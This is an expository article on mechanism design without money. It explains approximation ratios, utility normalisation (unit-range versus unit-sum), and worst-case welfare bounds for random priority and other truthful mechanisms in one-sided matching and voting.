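# Approximation ratios of truthful mechanisms for social welfare: definitions, normalisation choices and what the worst-case ratio measures

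## What the ratio is, and why utilities need a common scale

In economics and theoretical computer science, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome, possibly by lottery. A university uses a mechanism when it assigns rooms based on students' stated wishes, and so does a club when it elects its chair by ballot. Only the people concerned, called agents, know their own preferences, so they can misreport them to get a better room or chair. A mechanism is truthful if no agent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Truthful mechanisms usually achieve lower social welfare, which is the sum of everyone's utility, than an all-knowing planner could. The approximation ratio measures this loss in the worst case. It is the lowest value, across all possible inputs, of the mechanism's welfare divided by the best possible welfare.

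The approach goes back to Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001). They studied how to divide tasks among machines when only the owners know how fast their machines are. Their mechanisms could pay the owners, and they asked how close a truthful mechanism can come to the shortest possible completion time. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* (first version 2009), Procaccia and Tennenholtz dropped the payments, since these are illegal or unethical in settings such as organ donation or political decisions. They proposed deliberately giving up the optimal outcome to obtain truthfulness, and measuring how much is lost.

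Procaccia and Tennenholtz's main example is choosing where to put a facility on a street when each resident wants it close to home. The median of the reported addresses minimises the total distance, and choosing it is truthful because a resident can only move the median by claiming to live on its other side, which pushes it further away. The midpoint between the two outermost residents minimises the longest distance, but choosing it is not truthful, because the leftmost resident can drag it closer by claiming to live further left. Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that the longest distance can be twice the optimum under the best deterministic truthful mechanism, and 3/2 times the optimum under the best randomised one.

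### Truthful, and truthful on average

Take n agents and n items, with exactly one item for each agent and no money. This is the setting of Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*. Agent i has a valuation function $u_i$, which puts a number on each item. A profile $\mathbf u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ is one complete list of these functions, that is, one input. Write $J(\mathbf u)_i$ for the item that mechanism J gives agent i when the reports are $\mathbf u$, and $u_{-i}$ for everybody else's reports. Then J is truthful if for every agent i, every profile and every false report $\tilde u_i$

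$$u_i\big(J(u_i, u_{-i})_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(J(\tilde u_i, u_{-i})_i\big).$$

A randomised mechanism can meet this requirement in two senses. It is truthful in expectation if the inequality holds for expected utilities, so that no agent gains on average by lying. It is universally truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms, so that no agent gains by lying even if they know the coin flips in advance. Universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation, but not the other way round.

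The best-known mechanism for this setting, random priority (also called random serial dictatorship), meets the stricter standard. It puts the agents in random order, and each in turn gets the remaining item it reports as best. Whatever the order, an agent's report doesn't affect which items are left when its turn comes, and an honest report gets it the one it values most.

The rule that always picks the assignment with the highest total value is not truthful. Suppose three agents all rank items X, Y and Z in that order, with values (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). Every agent values X at 1, so the total is highest, at 1.9, when the first agent gets Y. One of the other two then gets Z, worth 0, but could have got Y by reporting a value of 0.95 for it.

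### The ratio and its two conventions

Social welfare in this setting is the sum of the agents' values for the items they receive. The approximation ratio of J is

$$\mathrm{ar}(J) \;=\; \inf_{\mathbf u}\; \frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_i u_i(J(\mathbf u)_i)\big]}{\max_{\mu}\sum_i u_i(\mu_i)},$$

where μ runs over all ways of assigning the items. The expectation covers only the mechanism's own coin flips. The profile is not random: the infimum goes over every profile, however odd. It is an infimum and not a minimum because profiles may come ever closer to the worst value without reaching it.

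Higher ratios are better, and a ratio of 1 means that the mechanism is always optimal. Many papers invert the fraction, which gives a number of at least 1, with lower being better. The inverted form is natural for costs, where the mechanism's result exceeds the optimum. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism a c-approximation if its cost is never more than c times the lowest possible. The 2 and 3/2 for the street are ratios of this kind.

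Some papers use the inverse ratio for welfare too. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give the ratio of random priority as Θ(1/√n), meaning that it shrinks like 1/√n as n grows, up to constant factors. *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (2017) gives the same result as Θ(√n). In work on voting, the inverse is often called distortion, which Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes as the worst ratio of the maximum welfare to the welfare achieved. Taking the reciprocal converts between the two conventions, but a proof that no mechanism can do better than some ratio is an upper bound when ratios are at most 1 and a lower bound when they are at least 1. From here on, welfare ratios are between 0 and 1, and only cost ratios are at least 1.

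### Numbers that fix preferences but not a scale

A mechanism may give an agent a lottery over items, so the numbers $u_i$ have to represent preferences over lotteries. They are normally interpreted as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which means that an agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. For example, a student who values three rooms at 10, 6 and 0 prefers the middle room for certain to a coin flip between the best and the worst (6 against 5), but prefers a 70 per cent chance of the best room and a 30 per cent chance of the worst to the middle room (7 against 6).

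Multiplying all three numbers by 2 and adding 100 gives 120, 112 and 100. Every lottery's expected value changes in the same way, so the student still ranks the lotteries in the same order and makes the same choices. In general, $u_i$ and $\alpha u_i + \beta$ represent the same preferences for any $\alpha > 0$ and any $\beta$. Economists call the change from one to the other a positive affine transformation.

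This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it matters when the values of several agents are added together. Suppose agents A and B share items X and Y under random priority, and A values them at (100, 0) and B at (1, 0). Both want X, and each gets it half the time. Welfare is 100 when A gets X and 1 when B does, so it averages 50.5, against an optimum of 100. Adding 100 to both of A's values changes neither A's preferences nor how random priority assigns the items, but it raises average welfare to 150.5 and the optimum to 200, because A gets the extra 100 with either item.

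| A's values (X, Y) | B's values (X, Y) | Average welfare | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 1, 0 | 50.5 | 100 | 0.505 |
| 200, 100 | 1, 0 | 150.5 | 200 | 0.7525 |
| 49.5, −50.5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |
| 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same two people and the same coin flip. The additive constant changes the ratio by raising or lowering the numerator and the denominator by the same amount. The multiplier changes it by altering how much one agent's losses count against the other's gains. The ratio is meaningful only once we choose one utility function from each agent's family of equivalent functions, and this choice is the normalisation.

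### Unit-range and unit-sum

Two normalisations dominate the literature. Under unit-range, each agent's worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Any valuation function reaches this form in one way only, by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the distance between the highest and the lowest:

$$u_i \;\mapsto\; \frac{u_i - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}.$$

Under unit-sum, each agent's values are non-negative and add up to 1. Values of (5, 3, 1) become (1, 0.5, 0) under unit-range and (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) under unit-sum.

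Unit-sum fixes the multiplier but takes the zero point as given. Adding 1 to each of that agent's values leaves the unit-range values at (1, 0.5, 0) but changes the unit-sum values to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). In the example of A and B, such a shift changes the ratio. If A's values are (100, 0), both agents have unit-sum values (1, 0), every assignment is optimal and the ratio is 1. If A's values are the equivalent (200, 100), the unit-sum values are (2/3, 1/3). The best assignment then gives X to B, for a total of 4/3, while random priority averages 1, so the ratio is 3/4. Unit-sum therefore makes sense only where zero already has a meaning, most obviously as the value of getting nothing.

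Unit-range and unit-sum also weigh agents differently. Someone who likes nine of ten items almost equally and dislikes the tenth has nine values close to 1 under unit-range, but only about 1/9 for each under unit-sum. Someone who cares about a single item has a value of 1 for it under both. Unit-sum therefore gives more weight to an agent's favourite item when the agent wants little else, whereas unit-range gives everyone's favourite the same weight. Aziz compares the fixed sum to each voter having one vote to spread over the alternatives.

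Neither scale follows from the preferences. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) concede that adding up utilities after such scaling is "arguably ad hoc", but they point out that range voting does the same. In range voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins.

### What happens with no scale at all

If agents can report any non-negative numbers and these are added up without rescaling, the ratio measures almost nothing for truthful mechanisms without payments. The argument starts from any mechanism that is truthful in expectation and a profile in which all n agents value item X at 1 and everything else at 0.

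1. There is one item X, so the n agents' probabilities of getting it add up to at most 1. Some agent, call it j, gets X with probability p ≤ 1/n.
2. Change j's value for X from 1 to a huge number L, leave everything else alone, and let p′ be j's new probability of getting X.
3. If p′ were larger than p, an agent whose true value is 1 would report L. If p′ were smaller than p, an agent whose true value is L would report 1. Truthfulness rules out both, so p′ = p.
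4. The optimum is now L, since j should have X. The mechanism gets at most L/n from j and at most 1 from everyone else, so the ratio is at most 1/n + 1/L.

With ten agents and L = 1,000 that is 0.101, and as L grows it falls to 1/n. (Papers often exclude ties between items; tiny distinct numbers in place of the zeros make no difference in the limit.)

Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) prove the corresponding result for voting in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*. With m outcomes and m agents who each want a different one, no truthful mechanism without money can guarantee a ratio above 1/m, even if it can sometimes choose no outcome.

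Random priority attains a ratio of 1/n. Each agent comes first in the order with probability 1/n and then takes its favourite item, so expected welfare is at least 1/n of the sum of the agents' highest values, and the optimum cannot exceed that sum. But a lottery that ignores the reports and assigns the items uniformly at random also attains 1/n. Each agent receives each item with probability 1/n, so expected welfare is the sum of all the values in the profile divided by n, which is at least the optimum divided by n. Judged by this ratio, then, no truthful mechanism beats ignoring the preferences. That seems a good reason to distrust the ratio in this form, since random priority plainly does better on most profiles anyone would care about.

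Step 3 also holds for many other profiles. An agent with values u and an agent with values 2u + 5 rank all lotteries the same way. If their reports led to lotteries of different worth, both agents would send whichever report led to the better one, and one of them would be lying. A truthful mechanism therefore cannot determine how large one agent's stakes are compared with another's. Payments change this, because agents then express their stakes in a common unit, money. The optimum in the denominator depends on those relative stakes, so without payments the ratio falls sharply.

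Both normalisations close the gap by removing this information from the denominator as well. An agent who wants only X must have the values (1, 0, …, 0), so when every agent wants only X, giving it to any of them is optimal. A mechanism can still get wrong how strongly an agent prefers one item to another, relative to its values for the other items.

### Rankings and numbers

Mechanisms differ in how much of that remaining information they use. An ordinal mechanism uses only the agents' rankings, while a cardinal mechanism may also use the numerical values. Random priority is ordinal, because an agent needs only its ranking to choose among the remaining items. An ordinal mechanism produces the same assignment for any two profiles with the same rankings, even if an agent's first choice is worth barely more than its second in one profile and exponentially more in the other. *Tight Efficiency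 Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) describes this limitation for another ordinal method of assigning items.

Whether a truthful mechanism can use the numbers at all is not obvious, since agents will exaggerate if exaggeration pays. It can, if the lottery makes exaggeration costly. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a voting rule for three candidates that comes from Feige and Tennenholtz, the quadratic lottery. It picks a voter at random and reads off α, the unit-range value which that voter reports for the second choice. It then elects the voter's first choice with probability (4 − α²)/6, the second with probability (1 + 2α)/6 and the third with probability (1 − 2α + α²)/6. If the true value of the second choice is β, the voter's expected utility is

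$$\frac{(4 - \alpha^2) + \beta(1 + 2\alpha)}{6},$$

which is highest at α = β. A voter with β = 0.5 gets about 0.79 by honesty and 0.75 by reporting either 0 or 1. A higher report makes the second choice likelier, but at the expense of the first choice as well as the third, and the quadratic terms set the rate of exchange so that honesty comes out best.

The quadratic lottery also shows why truthfulness in expectation is the weaker requirement. Reporting truthfully maximises a voter's expected utility, but a voter who knew the random draw could sometimes do better by lying. Suppose the rule draws a number between 0 and 1 and elects the first choice if the number is below (4 − α²)/6, which is 2/3 for α = 0 and 1/2 for α = 1. A voter who knew that the draw would be 0.6 would report α = 0 and be certain to get the first choice.

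### The best ratio of a class

A single mechanism's ratio says how good that mechanism is. To find out what truthfulness itself costs, or what a restriction to rankings costs, one needs the best ratio in a whole class C of mechanisms:

$$r(C) \;=\; \sup_{J \in C}\; \mathrm{ar}(J).$$

The designer picks the mechanism first, and the worst profile is then chosen for that mechanism. To prove a guarantee for the class, it is therefore enough to find one mechanism and show that it achieves the ratio on every profile. An impossibility bound must cover every mechanism, but the bad profile can differ from one mechanism to the next. In the example above, the agent whose value grew was the one the mechanism had favoured least. The best ratio also depends on the normalisation and the number of agents, so a ratio reported without them is hard to interpret.

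Enlarging a class of mechanisms cannot lower its best ratio. Allowing numbers as well as rankings, or requiring truthfulness only in expectation rather than universally, therefore never hurts, but an improvement needs proof. To show that one class has a higher best ratio than another, one needs a guarantee for the first that exceeds an impossibility bound for the second. Comparing two guarantees is not enough, because someone may find a better mechanism in the class with the lower guarantee, and neither is comparing two impossibility bounds.

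For elections with three candidates, unit-range values and many voters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that no ordinal truthful mechanism has a ratio above 0.641, while a mixture of the quadratic lottery and the rule that elects a random voter's favourite has a ratio above 0.660. Truthful mechanisms can therefore do slightly better when they use voters' numerical values, not just their rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues find the same kind of advantage when three agents share three items.

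Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem gives a wider gap. Its objective is a cost, so separating two classes of mechanisms requires a guarantee for one that is below the impossibility bound for the other. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee less than 2 times the optimal completion time, and that for two machines a universally truthful lottery achieves 7/4. They also conjectured that the best deterministic factor with m machines is m, which can be achieved by giving each task to the fastest machine and paying its owner the time of the second fastest. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

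With more than five machines, mechanisms that are truthful in expectation can guarantee a ratio of (m + 5)/2, which is better than the deterministic ratio of m. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that no such mechanism can guarantee less than (m + 1)/2, so randomness can roughly halve the ratio but not reduce it further. Their bound also covers universally truthful mechanisms, one of which achieves m/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than m. Weakening universal truthfulness to truthfulness in expectation therefore gains almost nothing when m is large.

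### Shuffling the names

Impossibility proofs have to cover every mechanism in a class, including those that treat agents differently for no reason. The symmetrisation lemma lets us ignore most of these. From any mechanism J, we can build a mechanism J′ that shuffles the agents' names at random, runs J on the shuffled reports and gives each agent the item that its temporary name received.

J′ is anonymous, meaning that its treatment of an agent does not depend on the agent's name, and its ratio is at least as high as that of J. On a profile $\mathbf u$, the expected welfare of J′ is the average, over all shuffles, of the welfare of J on the shuffled profile. Shuffling does not change the optimal welfare, because renaming people does not alter what they want. J achieves at least the fraction ar(J) of that optimum on every shuffled profile, since the ratio is a worst case over all profiles,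 so the average is also at least that fraction. J′ is also truthful in expectation, because the shuffle does not depend on the reports and no agent gains by lying under any single shuffle, so none gains on average.

Random priority arises this way from a fixed queue in which A always chooses before B. If A takes X and B's value for X is huge, the queue achieves close to zero as a fraction of the optimal welfare, so its worst-case ratio without normalisation is 0. Shuffling the names gives random priority for two agents, which has ratio 1/2. The lemma doesn't help with deterministic mechanisms, because the shuffle turns a deterministic rule into a lottery.

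For randomised mechanisms, a proof can assume that identical agents are treated equally. If all n agents report the same values, an anonymous mechanism gives each of them every item with the same probability, at most 1/n. In an election, one can also shuffle the candidates' names, and an ordinal mechanism stays ordinal. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combine these symmetries with a 1977 theorem of Allan Gibbard to reduce the truthful ordinal voting rules to mixtures of two simple kinds. One picks a random voter and elects a random candidate from that voter's top few. The other picks two candidates at random and holds a vote between them, with a coin flip if neither reaches a set threshold.

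## Random priority for assigning items: two scales, one answer

Without a common scale, random priority has a worst-case ratio of 1/n, the same as a uniformly random assignment that ignores what people want. The random assignment still has a ratio of 1/n under both unit-range and unit-sum. Suppose each of n agents wants a different item, valuing it at 1 and every other item at 0. The best assignment is worth n, and random priority always finds it, but a uniformly random assignment is worth only 1 on average. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority has a ratio of order 1/√n under both scales. With 10,000 agents, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

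The theorem also shows that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a ratio of higher order than 1/√n, even if it uses numerical values, and that no ordinal mechanism does, even if it is not truthful. The proof combines a guarantee for random priority with two bad profiles, one for ordinal mechanisms and one for truthful ones.

### Pushing every value towards 0 or 1

A guarantee has to hold for every profile, and there are infinitely many. Because random priority is ordinal, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues can ignore nearly all of them. Fix a unit-range profile and its optimal assignment. Pick one agent and take the block of its values that lie clearly between 0 and 1. Add the same amount x to every value in the block, keeping x small enough that the block does not run into the agent's other values. The agent's ranking stays the same, so random priority assigns the items with the same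 probabilities as before. The expected welfare and the value of the fixed assignment both change linearly in x, so their ratio has the form

$$\frac{ax+b}{cx+d}.$$

Over the whole interval, a function of this form only rises, only falls or stays constant. Moving the block in one of the two directions therefore never raises the ratio, so the block can keep moving that way until at least one value is within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. (If another assignment becomes the best along the way, the true ratio is even lower.) Repeating this step for the remaining values in between produces a profile in which every value is within ε of 0 or 1, which Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call quasi-combinatorial.

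The three agents from the earlier example, with values (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), all rank the items alike, so under random priority each agent has a 1/3 chance of getting each item. The expected total value is 1.5 and the optimum is 1.9, a ratio of 0.79. Raising the 0.9 to 1 lowers the ratio to 0.77. Then lowering the 0.5 to 0 brings it to 0.68, and also lowering the 0.1 to 0 brings it to 2/3.

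### Counting good and bad agents

In a near-0-or-1 profile, the optimal welfare is almost exactly a whole number k, because the best assignment gives k agents an item worth nearly 1 to them and gives the other n − k agents items worth almost nothing to them. If k is at most √n, the first agent in the random order gets its favourite item, worth 1, so the ratio is at least 1/k, which is at least 1/√n.

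For larger k, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues follow random priority turn by turn. A waiting agent is good if its item in the best assignment is worth nearly 1 to it and is still available, and bad otherwise. When a good agent's turn comes, it gets that item or one it likes more, so it adds nearly 1 to the welfare, whereas a bad agent may add nothing.

At the start there are k good agents. Each turn removes at most two of them: the agent who chooses, and the agent who should have had the chosen item. After l turns, then, at least k − 2l of the n − l waiting agents are good, and the next turn adds at least (k − 2l)/(n − l) to expected welfare, apart from terms that vanish with ε. Adding up the turns until the good agents may have run out gives

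$$\sum_{l=0}^{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor} \frac{k-2l}{n-l} \;\ge\; \frac{k^2}{4n}.$$

Dividing by the optimum k gives a ratio of at least k/(4n), which is at least 1/(4√n) when k ≥ √n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues round more loosely in the intermediate steps and state a ratio of at least 1/(20√n) for n ≥ 400. For n < 400, the simple guarantee of 1/n is already larger than 1/(20√n).

The counting argument is pessimistic because it assumes that every choice spoils the prospects of another good agent. With 100 agents, it is weakest when the optimum is about 20. It then guarantees a welfare of about 1, which is no more than the first agent's favourite item provides by itself.

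### A hundred agents with the same ranking

An example with 100 agents shows that random priority can do this badly. All the agents rank the items in order from 1 to 100. Agent 1 values item 1 at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0. Agent 2 values the first two items at nearly 1, agent 3 the first three, and so on up to agent 10. The other ninety agents value only item 1. Tiny differences between the values keep every ranking strict.

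The best assignment gives item 1 to agent 1, item 2 to agent 2 and so on, for a total of about 10. All agents rank the items identically, so random priority gives each agent every item with equal probability. Expected welfare is the sum of all the values in the profile divided by 100. The first ten agents contribute 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 to the sum and the other ninety contribute 90, so expected welfare is 1.45 and the ratio is about 0.145. Nearly all of the loss comes from items 2 to 10. Item 10, for instance, has only a 1 in 100 chance of going to the one agent who values it.

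No ordinal mechanism can avoid this loss. By the symmetrisation lemma, one may assume that the mechanism treats agents with identical rankings identically, and rankings alone do not distinguish agent 10 from an agent who wants only item 1. The limit therefore also applies to probabilistic serial, an ordinal, non-truthful mechanism that economists often prefer to random priority. As Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out, it has no better guarantee even if everyone reports honestly.

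If √n of the n agents have the graded values, the same construction gives an average welfare of just under 1.5, while the optimum is √n.

### Why numbers do not rescue truthful mechanisms

A mechanism that uses numbers could do well on this profile, since agent 10's reported values would show that it cares about item 10 and that the ninety others do not. Proving the limit for truthful mechanisms requires a profile in which acting on such a report would tempt other agents to lie. A version of the profile from Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, with rounder numbers, has 10,000 agents. One hundred are specialists, each of whom values a different item at 1 and everything else at nearly 0. The other 9,900 form a crowd, and they all value the same further item, the star, at 1, each of the hundred specialist items at 0.01, and everything else at nearly 0.

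1. Take any anonymous truthful mechanism, and suppose that one specialist had the crowd's values instead. The crowd would then have 9,901 identical members, whom the mechanism must treat alike. All the items together are worth 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 to such an agent, so each member expects at most 2/9,901, or about 0.0002.
2. This agent could falsely report the specialist's values. If that report brings the specialist's item with probability p, the lie is worth at least 0.01p to it. Truthfulness requires 0.01p to be no more than 0.0002, so p is at most about 0.02.
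3. The genuine specialist sends exactly the same report in exactly the same circumstances, so it too gets its item with probability at most 0.02.
4. The star adds at most 1 to welfare. The specialists add at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the crowd gets at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 out of the specialist items. The total is about 4, against an optimum of 101.

No truthful mechanism for 10,000 agents can therefore have a ratio above about 0.04. The argument works only if the crowd's value for the specialist items is in a narrow range around 0.01. If it were much lower, members of the crowd would have little reason to pose as specialists, and if it were much higher, giving them these items would lose little welfare. For n agents, the best value is about 1/√n, which gives an upper bound of about 4/√n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use a profile that gives a weaker bound of 16/√n.

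### Carrying the result over to unit-sum

The profile of a hundred identical rankings is far less damaging under the other scale, where each agent's values must add up to 1. Agent 10 then values ten items at 0.1 each. The best assignment is worth only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, while random priority averages exactly 1, so the ratio rises from 0.145 to 0.34.

Under unit-sum, a different profile gives the bad ratio for ordinal mechanisms. The 100 agents form ten groups of ten, and each group has its own favourite among ten popular items. In each group, one agent values only the favourite, at nearly 1. The other nine value all ten popular items at about 0.1 each but rank them in the same order as the first agent. An ordinal mechanism cannot tell which agent values only the favourite, so that agent gets it with probability at most 1/10. Total welfare is at most about 1.9, while the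 optimum is about 10. For truthful mechanisms, the earlier example with the specialists and the crowd still works, because halving the crowd's values makes each agent's values sum to 1 and doesn't change the argument about lying.

Proving the guarantee for random priority takes more care, because a unit-sum agent's favourite item may be worth very little to them. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues split the profiles by the size of the optimal welfare.

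If the optimum is below a certain multiple of √n, it is enough to show that random priority always achieves a welfare of at least 1. With probability l/n, an agent is among the first l to choose and so gets one of its l favourite items. Each agent therefore does at least as well as with a uniform lottery over all the items, which is worth 1/n to it, so the n agents together get at least 1.

If the optimum is many times √n, the proof turns the profile into a unit-range one. It first sets each agent's lowest value to 0, which lowers the optimum by at most 1/n. It then adds one item that everybody values at 1 and one agent who wants only that item. Every agent's values then run from 0 to 1, so the unit-range guarantee applies to the enlarged problem. The additions change random priority's welfare by at most 2, which is small compared with an optimum of this size, so random priority still achieves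 at least half of the guaranteed ratio on the original problem.

The two scales agree on random priority only because it is randomised. According to *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen, 2026), the best ratio a deterministic ordinal mechanism can achieve under unit-sum is of order 1/n². The ratio can be this low when, for example, 100 agents choose from 100 items in a fixed order. Agent 1 values every item at about 0.01 but item 1 slightly more, so it takes item 1. Agent 2 wants only item 1 and settles for item 2, agent 3 wants only item 2 and settles for item 3, and so on. Total welfare is about 0.01, while the optimum is about 99. Under unit-range, agent 1's value for item 1 is rescaled to 1, so total welfare is 1 and the ratio is about 1/n.

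Numerical information can help a deterministic rule here. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025), the rule receives a forecast of each agent's values for its k favourite items, as well as the rankings. The rule, which is not required to be truthful, achieves a ratio of order k/n if the forecast is right and still of order 1/n² if it is wrong.

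### Guarantees that depend on the size of the optimum

A single worst-case number conceals where the bad profiles are. Working independently, Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2018), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, bounded random priority's welfare in terms of the optimum. They require only that values lie between 0 and 1, so an agent's favourite item may be worth much less than 1. If the optimum is W, random priority achieves an expected welfare of at least

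$$\frac{W^2}{e\,n},$$

where e is about 2.718. They keep account of what remains of the optimal assignment as random priority proceeds. On each turn the agent who chooses gets at least as much value as it would have had from its own item in that assignment, if that item is still there. The only uncompensated loss is that it may take another agent's item, and one such loss is at most 1. Adamczyk and colleagues show that these losses add up to no more than n(1 − e^(−W/n)) on average, and subtracting this from W gives the bound.

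They also show that little improvement is possible. For any truthful mechanism and any k up to n, there is a profile with optimal welfare k on which the mechanism achieves at most about k²/n. In this profile, the agents and items form k separate groups. Everyone in a group wants the same item, but one agent values it at 1 and the rest value it at almost nothing. A truthful mechanism cannot favour the agent with the high value, for the same reason as in the argument without any scale, so each group yields welfare of about k/n.

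For 100 agents the two bounds compare as follows.

| Optimum | Random priority achieves at least | As a share of the optimum | Limit for truthful mechanisms on the worst profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 4% | 1 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 18% | 25 |
| 100 | 36.8 | 37% | 100 |

Random priority thus does badly only when the optimum is small compared with the number of agents, meaning that even the best assignment would satisfy few of them. Caragiannis and colleagues note that it achieves a constant share of the optimum on profiles drawn at random.

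The top row cannot occur under unit-range or unit-sum, since random priority always achieves welfare of at least 1 on both scales. Dividing the larger of 1 and W²/(en) by W gives a ratio of at least 1/√(en), or about 0.61/√n. Adamczyk and colleagues state this for unit-range, and the same calculation works for unit-sum.

They also found that random priority does badly on the near-0-or-1 profiles because of the tiny differences between values. If every value is exactly 0 or 1 and agents break ties at random, random priority achieves at least a third of the optimum on every profile. For the hundred agents above, that is a welfare of at least 3.3 instead of 1.45. Once item 1 is gone, the ninety agents who wanted only that item choose at random among the remaining items. In the original profile they take item 2 and then item 3, because of differences too small to affect anyone's welfare.

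### What "asymptotically best" leaves open

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call random priority asymptotically the best truthful mechanism and the best ordinal one, meaning that no other mechanism of either kind can have a ratio that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/log n. But their proven bounds are far apart. With 10,000 agents, the lower bound 1/(20√n) is 0.0005 and the upper bound 16/√n is 0.16, 320 times as large. With 256 agents or fewer, the upper bound is at least 1, so it excludes nothing. The sharper calculations above narrow the gap considerably.

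| Unit-range, 10,000 agents | Ratio at least | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| Random priority, constants of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
| Random priority, bound of Adamczyk and colleagues and the identical rankings | 0.0061 | 0.015 |
| Best truthful mechanism, same lower bound and the specialists' profile | 0.0061 | 0.04 |

Random priority's ratio is therefore known to within a factor of about 2.5. A truthful mechanism with a ratio several times higher at every size would still be consistent with the theorem, and that difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a mechanism for 10,000 people.

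For three agents a better mechanism exists. Under unit-range, random priority's ratio is 2/3, and no ordinal mechanism does better. The worst profile is the one that the pushing argument produced, in which one agent values its top two items at nearly 1 and the two others value only the first. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues improve on this by changing what happens to the agent who chooses first. Instead of taking its favourite outright, that agent faces the cubic lottery, which comes from Feige and Tennenholtz, as the quadratic lottery does. If the agent reports a value of α for its second choice, it gets

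- its first choice with probability (6 − 2α³)/8,
- its second with probability (1 + 3α²)/8,
- its third with probability (1 − 3α² + 2α³)/8.

An agent whose true value for the second choice is β does best by reporting α = β. The next agent takes the better of the two remaining items and the last agent gets the one left, so neither has a reason to lie.

On random priority's worst profile, this hybrid averages a welfare of 1.46 against an optimum of 2, a ratio of 0.73. An agent who likes its top two items almost equally now gets the second of them half the time when it goes first, leaving the contested item to an agent who wants nothing else. The hybrid has a different worst profile, where its ratio is 0.699, which Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues computed with optimisation software. The advantage over 2/3 is small, but it shows that mechanisms using only rankings do not always achieve the best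 ratio. Their method becomes impractical beyond about four agents because the number of profiles to check grows too fast. They also leave open whether random priority is exactly the best ordinal mechanism for every n.

How well random priority compares with other mechanisms also depends on the benchmark. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) measures mechanisms against the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' utilities rather than their sum. By that measure, the paper's truthful mechanism, which uses numerical values, significantly outperforms every ordinal mechanism, including random priority and the non-truthful ones.

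### Letting people misreport

Instead of requiring truthfulness, a designer can let agents misreport and measure the welfare in a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Because a mechanism may have several equilibria, *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) uses the price of anarchy, which is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Its inverse can be compared directly with the approximation ratio.

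Random priority has equilibria besides honest reporting, but when values are distinct none of them changes the assignment. When an agent's turn comes, it only needs to have ranked its best remaining item above the others still available, and the order of those others doesn't affect what anyone receives. Every equilibrium therefore has a ratio of at least order 1/√n.

In probabilistic serial, all agents "eat" items at the same speed, starting with their favourite and moving to the next when an item runs out. The share of an item that an agent eats is its probability of receiving that item. An agent can sometimes gain by eating in a different order, but Christodoulou and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same order as random priority's. They show that if an agent switched to starting with the item it gets in the best assignment, that item would still last at least a quarter as long as before.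 In equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so each already gets at least what the switch would give it. Since n agents need time j/n to eat j whole items, the j-th item to run out lasts until at least j/n. Adding up these bounds gives a welfare of roughly k²/(8n) when the optimum is k, the same form as in the counting argument for random priority.

Under unit-sum, no mechanism has a worst-case ratio of a better order of magnitude than random priority's. Take ten groups of ten agents again, and let the members of group j value every item at about 0.01 and item j slightly more. In any equilibrium, some member of group j gets item j with probability at most 1/10. Now suppose that one such agent in each group instead values item j at 1 and everything else at 0. These ten agents have no reason to change their reports, because with either set of values each wants the highest possible chance of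 its group's item. The same reports are therefore still an equilibrium. These ten agents get at most 1/10 each, or 1 in total, and the other ninety get about 0.9 between them. The optimum is about 10.9, so the ratio is at most about 0.17.

This argument relies on unit-sum treating almost flat values and all-or-nothing values differently, although they represent the same preferences over lotteries. Unit-range would turn both into 1 for item j and 0 for the rest, so the proof fails there. Christodoulou and colleagues left open whether a non-truthful mechanism can do better under unit-range. They proved only a weaker limit, of order 1/n^(1/4), and only for approximate equilibria, in which agents may forgo small gains. With 10,000 agents that limit is of order 0.1, against 0.01 for truthful mechanisms.

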